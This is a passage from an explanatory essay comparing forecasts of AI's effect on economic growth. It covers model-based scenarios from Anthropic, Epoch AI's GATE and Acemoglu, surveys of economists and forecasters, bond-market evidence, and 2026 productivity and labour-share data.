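- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
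- Workers who lose a task to AI never move to another one.

With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of everything it produced. OpenAI's Stargate, one of the largest projects planned at the time, was expected to cost $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they can't fully explain it. But the gap may also mean that the model overstates the returns on AI investment.

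One likely reason is that the model lets AI replace people in every task without robots or other equipment, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges. Wages worldwide total about $50 trillion a year. If chips alone could earn most of that, spending $25 trillion on them might make sense. If firms also had to build hundreds of millions of robots, the same chips would earn much less at first. The model also has a single planner choose investment to maximise everyone's consumption, whereas real companies compete and can't be sure of keeping the profits.

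Other simplifications make the forecast too low. General technology never improves in *GATE*, and AI does no research outside its own hardware and software.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues take the opposite approach to physical work in their paper for the Anthropic Institute. AI affects only cognitive jobs, which employ 62% of US workers, and robots make no rapid advances. This is the main reason they stop at 2030. They extend the equation that Acemoglu uses by separating what AI can do from how often people use it:

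productivity gain ≈ labour share × tasks AI affects × adoption × gain per task

The gain per task is in natural logarithms, so the extreme scenario's 123% gain enters as 0.80. With a labour share of 0.6, the result is 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, slightly above the exact solution.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
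| Productivity gain on each task done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Productivity of the whole economy, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| US GDP in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The dollar figures come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets readers enter their own assumptions. At 15% a year, an economy doubles in about five years. Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years because its 15.4% growth rate is compounded continuously, which is equivalent to 16.6% a year.

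GDP rises by more than productivity because AI also increases investment. When a computer takes over a task, its owner receives the money that used to pay a worker, so investors build more computers. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI.

The US capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra 56% is worth about two years. Building that much between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would each year take more than half of what GDP would be without AI, on top of normal investment. Foreign investment and cheaper computers could cover some of this, but the scenario's capital growth is still optimistic.

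Apart from the AI inputs, the supply of capital matters most for GDP. In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% increase in the return on capital, and GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% higher than without AI. GDP would be 21% higher if the capital stock grew by only 1%, and 43% higher if investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return. Owners of capital receive almost all of the gain in the extreme scenario. Total income from work is about the same as without AI, and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

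Growth of 15% could not last long in this model without robots. By the same bottleneck formula, if AI did all cognitive work for free and everyone moved to other jobs, output would rise about sevenfold. At 15.4% a year, the economy would make that entire gain in under 13 years.

The paper presents these as scenarios, not predictions, and gives no probabilities. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if customers and investors expect it to have large effects, so the inputs deserve more scrutiny than the algebra. For example, the estimate of how many tasks AI already affects comes from Claude usage data, and the values for 2030 are assumptions. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, although Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data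 already show.

### How one equation gives such different answers

Acemoglu's equation gives a productivity gain of 0.66%, and the extreme scenario's version of it gives 14.4%, about 22 times as much. In the extreme scenario, AI does 6.5 times as many tasks (30%, compared with 4.6% in Acemoglu's estimate) and saves 3.3 times as much on each one. Because these inputs are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each produce a very large disagreement about the result. For the same reason, the results of the modest and extreme scenarios differ twentyfold, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three.

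Lower adoption alone would cut the gain from 14.4% to 4.8% if people used AI for only 20% of the tasks it affected in the extreme scenario. Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

Timing widens the gap in growth rates further. Acemoglu spreads the gain he estimates over ten years, while most of the gain in the extreme scenario arrives after 2027. In that scenario's last year before 2030, AI adds about 6 percentage points to productivity growth, nearly a hundred times Acemoglu's yearly figure.

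Researchers also measure the inputs differently. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Korinek and colleagues' figure for 2026 reflects the tasks for which people already use Claude. A job could count as exposed under Penn Wharton's measure long before anyone doing it used AI.

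In simulations by the research organisation RAND, annual GDP growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher if AI can replace workers completely than if it only assists them. This is an upper bound, because the simulations assume that such AI is safe and that firms deploy it successfully.

Growth rates in two models are much closer when AI does the same share of work in both. With AI doing 30% of tasks, growth is about 15% a year in Anthropic's extreme scenario and just over 20% in GATE. The models differ more in when AI reaches that share and whether it goes on to do physical work. Jones and Tonetti's two simulated futures also diverge mainly because machines improve faster in one than in the other.

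None of the main versions includes strong feedback from AI to research in general. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the research budget grows only as fast as GDP, and the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this a lower bound because their model can't produce the explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues find when research sectors speed one another up. If AI greatly accelerates science, even the high forecasts could be too low.

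The table compares the models' main assumptions. For Anthropic's scenarios, peak growth means growth in the year before 2030, when the model ends.

| Model | Tasks automated or assisted | Speed of adoption | Physical work | Feedback to research | Peak growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% after ten years | 23% of suitable tasks in ten years | Largely unaffected | None | Under 0.2 points above trend |
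| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks each year | Immediate | Same as other work | None in main model | 2% |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | All within 20 or 5 years | Immediate, if there are enough machines | Same as other work | None in main model | 18% |
| GATE, default | All eventually | Immediate | AI does it without robots | AI hardware and software only | Over 30% |
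| GATE, slowed down | All eventually | Immediate, but workers can't switch tasks | AI does it without robots | AI hardware and software only, with less investment | 12% at 40% automation, over 30% near full automation |
| Anthropic, modest | 4% by 2030 | 20% of affected tasks | Unaffected | Very weak | 2.4% |
| Anthropic, substantial | 12% by 2030 | 40% of affected tasks | Unaffected | Very weak | 5.4% |
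| Anthropic, extreme | 30% by 2030 | 60% of affected tasks | Unaffected | Weak | 15.4% |

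## What forecasters, financial markets and current data indicate

The growth models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about AI. Economists can check those assumptions against surveys, bond prices and official statistics, which mostly point to growth near its recent pace. But these sources are much better evidence about the next few years than about an economy in which machines can do almost all work.

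### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with an outstanding record in predicting world events, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. It asked them which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030:

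- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

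The scenarios describe what AI can do, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's average probability of rapid progress and its median forecasts of annual US growth.

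| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2045–49 | Growth 2025–29 if rapid | Growth 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The 2.5% forecast is close to the 2.4% that US growth averaged over the five years before the survey. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison are lower, between 1.9% and 2.1%. Many economists also expected an ageing population, less immigration and trade wars to slow growth, so they seem to expect AI to offset these effects.

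Rapid AI progress adds only one percentage point to the economists' forecast of annual growth for 2045–49, but that would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. The US last grew faster than 3.5% a year over a decade in 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. The economists' growth forecast under rapid progress is far below the 15% in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030.

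There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. Assuming rapid AI progress, the typical economist's 80% range for growth in 2045–49 is 1% to 7%. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more. A few respondents put −100% at the bottom of their range because they thought AI might cause human extinction. Still, no group's median is close to 30%.

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The economists also mentioned limited supplies of chips and energy, and the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robotic factories. Those who forecast the fastest growth mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

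Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists who responded came from the group chosen for being well known. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for this barely changed the results. The survey's display of past growth rates next to the questions is a more serious concern, because it may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

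Forecasts may also depend on whether researchers ask people about AI or about growth. Korinek and colleagues asked US adults what they expected of AI and put the answers into their growth model. The median answers matched the substantial scenario, in which AI raises GDP by about 8% by 2030. Either people don't connect their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about GDP, or the model overstates AI's effect on GDP.

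### Does rapid progress mean full automation?

Taken literally, the rapid scenario is close to full automation. In it, AI agents run companies as well as highly competent chief executives, factory robots can do the work that requires the most dexterity, and people mainly set the overall direction. In Korinek and Suh's model, an economy that automates every task grows by 18% a year, even if AI does no research. By contrast, the median economist expects 3.5% growth some 15 to 20 years after AI gains these abilities.

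The economists' other answers help explain the gap. If progress is rapid, they expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% at the start of 2025. They also expect generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours, and workers to receive 45% of output. In such an economy, most people would still have jobs and many would use AI as a tool. Human work would remain a bottleneck, so growth of 3.5% would be unsurprising.

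The survey is therefore evidence that economists doubt that AI would be doing nearly all work by 2050, even if it were able to. It is much weaker evidence of how fast they think a fully automated economy would grow, because few of them seem to have made forecasts for one. Karger and colleagues also report that some respondents departed from the scenario as described, usually by imagining faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

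Karger and colleagues also estimated the sources of variation in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29. About 79% comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, 16% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how fast AI will advance. In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that forecasters mainly disagree about AI. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that starting beliefs may keep the two camps far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

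The 0.3% probably understates the role of AI progress, especially in the long-run forecasts, because the scenarios stop at 2030. If two economists agree about AI in 2030 but only one expects full automation by 2040, the method counts their different forecasts for 2050 as a disagreement about economics.

The result explains why faster AI progress may not move these forecasts much. Weighting the economists' growth forecasts for the three scenarios (2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%) by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5% for 2025–29. If the economists were certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by less than a percentage point, to 3.3%. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely but made similar economic forecasts.

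### Individual forecasts in late 2026

Several people who follow AI closely have since shortened their timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by how fast AI had advanced in fields where computers can check the answers, such as mathematics, and inferred that AI research would follow.

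Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the review of objections to explosive growth, is more cautious. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving its own software without more computers. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu had expected human-level AI to take another three decades.

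Even Erdil's forecast is hard to reconcile with the median economist's. If full automation is more likely than not by 2040, it will probably arrive before 2045–49, the period for which the median economist expects growth of 2.5%. Both forecasts can be right only if full automation barely raises growth or takes many more years to raise it.

These shorter timelines are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes many of them as reactions to the same METR report and worries that some people are overreacting. Superintelligence is also not the same as economic growth. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues that current models couldn't automate all office work because they lack basic abilities to learn.

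The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that GDP growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, though they accept that AI's abilities are exploding. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline and contrast it with forecasts by AI insiders, such as the 10–15% suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

One recommended approach is to ask how much richer people will be in 15 years and work out the growth rate from that. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase takes 16.6%. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 requires 6.1% a year for the other ten.

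In their view, double-digit growth needs five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever machines make, enough buyers and investment, no hugely destructive cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up research. Faster research isn't strictly necessary, since the economy in the earlier example with $30,000 machine workers grows by 15% a year without any improvement in technology. Fast automation is the hardest condition to meet within 15 years because factories and robots take so long to build.

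Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 14%, so the bet tests only the most extreme forecasts.

### What interest rates reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their expectations may be more carefully considered than survey answers. A 2023 essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, and their later working paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, proposed inferring those expectations from real interest rates (interest rates after subtracting expected inflation). People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, or if they expect to die soon. If either belief were common, people would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates.

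A standard formula for the real interest rate r is

r = δ + γg + m

Here δ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and m is the yearly risk of extinction. If δ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If they expected 10% growth, the rate would be 11%.

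Chow and colleagues compared inflation-linked bonds with growth forecasts in several countries and found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. They also cite studies in which people who expect shorter lives save less. Because long-term real rates were fairly low when they wrote, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

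The test is weaker when investors are unsure. Suppose they see a 25% chance that everyone will be so rich when a 30-year bond matures that its payment will be worth almost nothing to them. The bond loses about a quarter of its value, because its payment is worth as much as before in the other 75% of cases. This raises the yearly yield by only −ln(0.75) / 30, or about one percentage point, however large the boom. A 25% chance of extinction has the same effect. A 14% chance of either would add half a point, which other influences on interest rates could easily hide.

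Shorter-term bonds are a better test of whether investors expect a boom soon. If investors saw a 50% chance of such a boom within ten years, the yield on a ten-year bond would be almost seven percentage points higher. At the start of 2026, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded a little under 2%. Investors must therefore have put the chance below 50%, unless real rates would otherwise have been around −5%. They might still have seen a moderate chance of a boom within 30 years.

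Thirty-year real yields were about 2.5% at the start of 2026, up from below zero in 2021. AI probably explains little of this rise. Much of it came in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, as central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. Heavy government borrowing has also pushed yields up, as has borrowing by companies to build data centres, but the companies' borrowing shows only that they expect a profit. In the late 1990s, the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at yields close to 4%, and explosive growth did not follow.

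Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) avoid some of these problems in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by looking at how US bond yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had convinced investors that extreme growth or extinction was more likely, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, they fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors either expected less growth than before or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But there were few releases, and other news also moves bond prices over several weeks. Investors might also have become more confident in AI generally even if those particular models disappointed them.

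The formula also treats everyone as a single saver. If workers expect AI to take their jobs, they may save more, which would lower interest rates even if the owners of AI companies expect to get rich. Low real rates are good evidence against a widely expected boom, but weaker evidence against one whose gains would go to a few people.

### Growth, productivity and wages in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November, which means output rose by about 1.1% in three months. AI investment and consumer spending both contributed. One strong quarter is weak evidence of the trend, and the survey's forecasts are for averages over five years.

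Output per hour worked is a better guide to whether AI is making the economy more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it had risen by 2.1% over the year, compared with an average of 1.9% a year over the five years before the survey. The economists in the survey expected it to grow by 2.0% a year in 2025–29 if AI progress was slow, 2.5% if it was moderate and 3.2% if it was rapid. So far, growth is closest to their slow scenario, even though AI has advanced quickly.

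Much of AI's visible effect on GDP comes from building data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that this has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the money goes to imported equipment. GDP counts a data centre when a company builds it, even if its AI never makes anyone more productive. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

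Workers' share of income has changed more noticeably. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times, and 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so it is lower than the 60% that Korinek and colleagues use. Most models of automation predict a falling labour share, but the US share was falling long before generative AI.

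World growth is not accelerating either. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.3% growth for the year, close to the average of recent decades.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to read such data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that growth can explode only if computers and software are good enough substitutes for other inputs, including workers. If they are, several economic statistics should change before growth takes off. In his data, most were not changing as he expected. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital were rising as expected, but so slowly that he put a singularity about a century or more away.

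| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Nordhaus's result | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that get cheaper fast | No | No: computing's share of income has fallen since 2000 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Not clearly: output per hour rose 2.1% over the year |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Yes: employees' share is near a record low |
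| Capital grows faster than output | No | Unclear: AI investment is large but still small next to all capital |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Yes, slowly | Probably, given the spending on data centres |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | Probably not: pay is rising more slowly than output |

The fourth row shows that the investment boom is still at an early stage. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested about $448 billion in 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Karger and colleagues. This is about 1.5% of US GDP. The US capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so this investment would have added only 0.4% to the stock even if all of it had bought equipment in the United States.

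Wages are the least reliable of these signs. Nordhaus expects them to soar because, in his model, workers become scarce relative to computers. In Hanson's 2001 model, wages fall while growth speeds up, because machines can do every job. Slow wage growth is therefore evidence against Nordhaus's kind of singularity but not Hanson's.

Nordhaus's tests give much the same results as they did in 2021, and the same two suggest faster growth. But he estimated his dates by extending past trends. If employees' share of income fell by half a percentage point a year, it would take about a century to reach zero, but it would take far less time if automation sped up.

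### Why early data say little about late automation

Growth can stay ordinary for a long time even on a path that ends in an explosion. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year and can do those tasks in unlimited amounts, while the displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the speed of automation never changes, but growth does:

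| Share of tasks automated | Average growth from automation |
|---|---|
| From 0% to 5% | 2% a year |
| From 45% to 50% | 4% a year |
| From 90% to 95% | 32% a year |

Growth rises because each additional percentage point of automation takes over a larger share of the remaining work. An economist who saw only the first five years would have no reason to expect the growth in the last five. In practice, the rise would be even harder to see at first, because firms save little when a machine has only just become cheaper than a worker, and ordinary booms and recessions can change annual growth by several percentage points.

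Present growth is equally consistent with automation that stops halfway. If people permanently kept half of the tasks, growth from automation would end after reaching 4% a year, but the statistics up to that point would be the same as if automation were going to continue.
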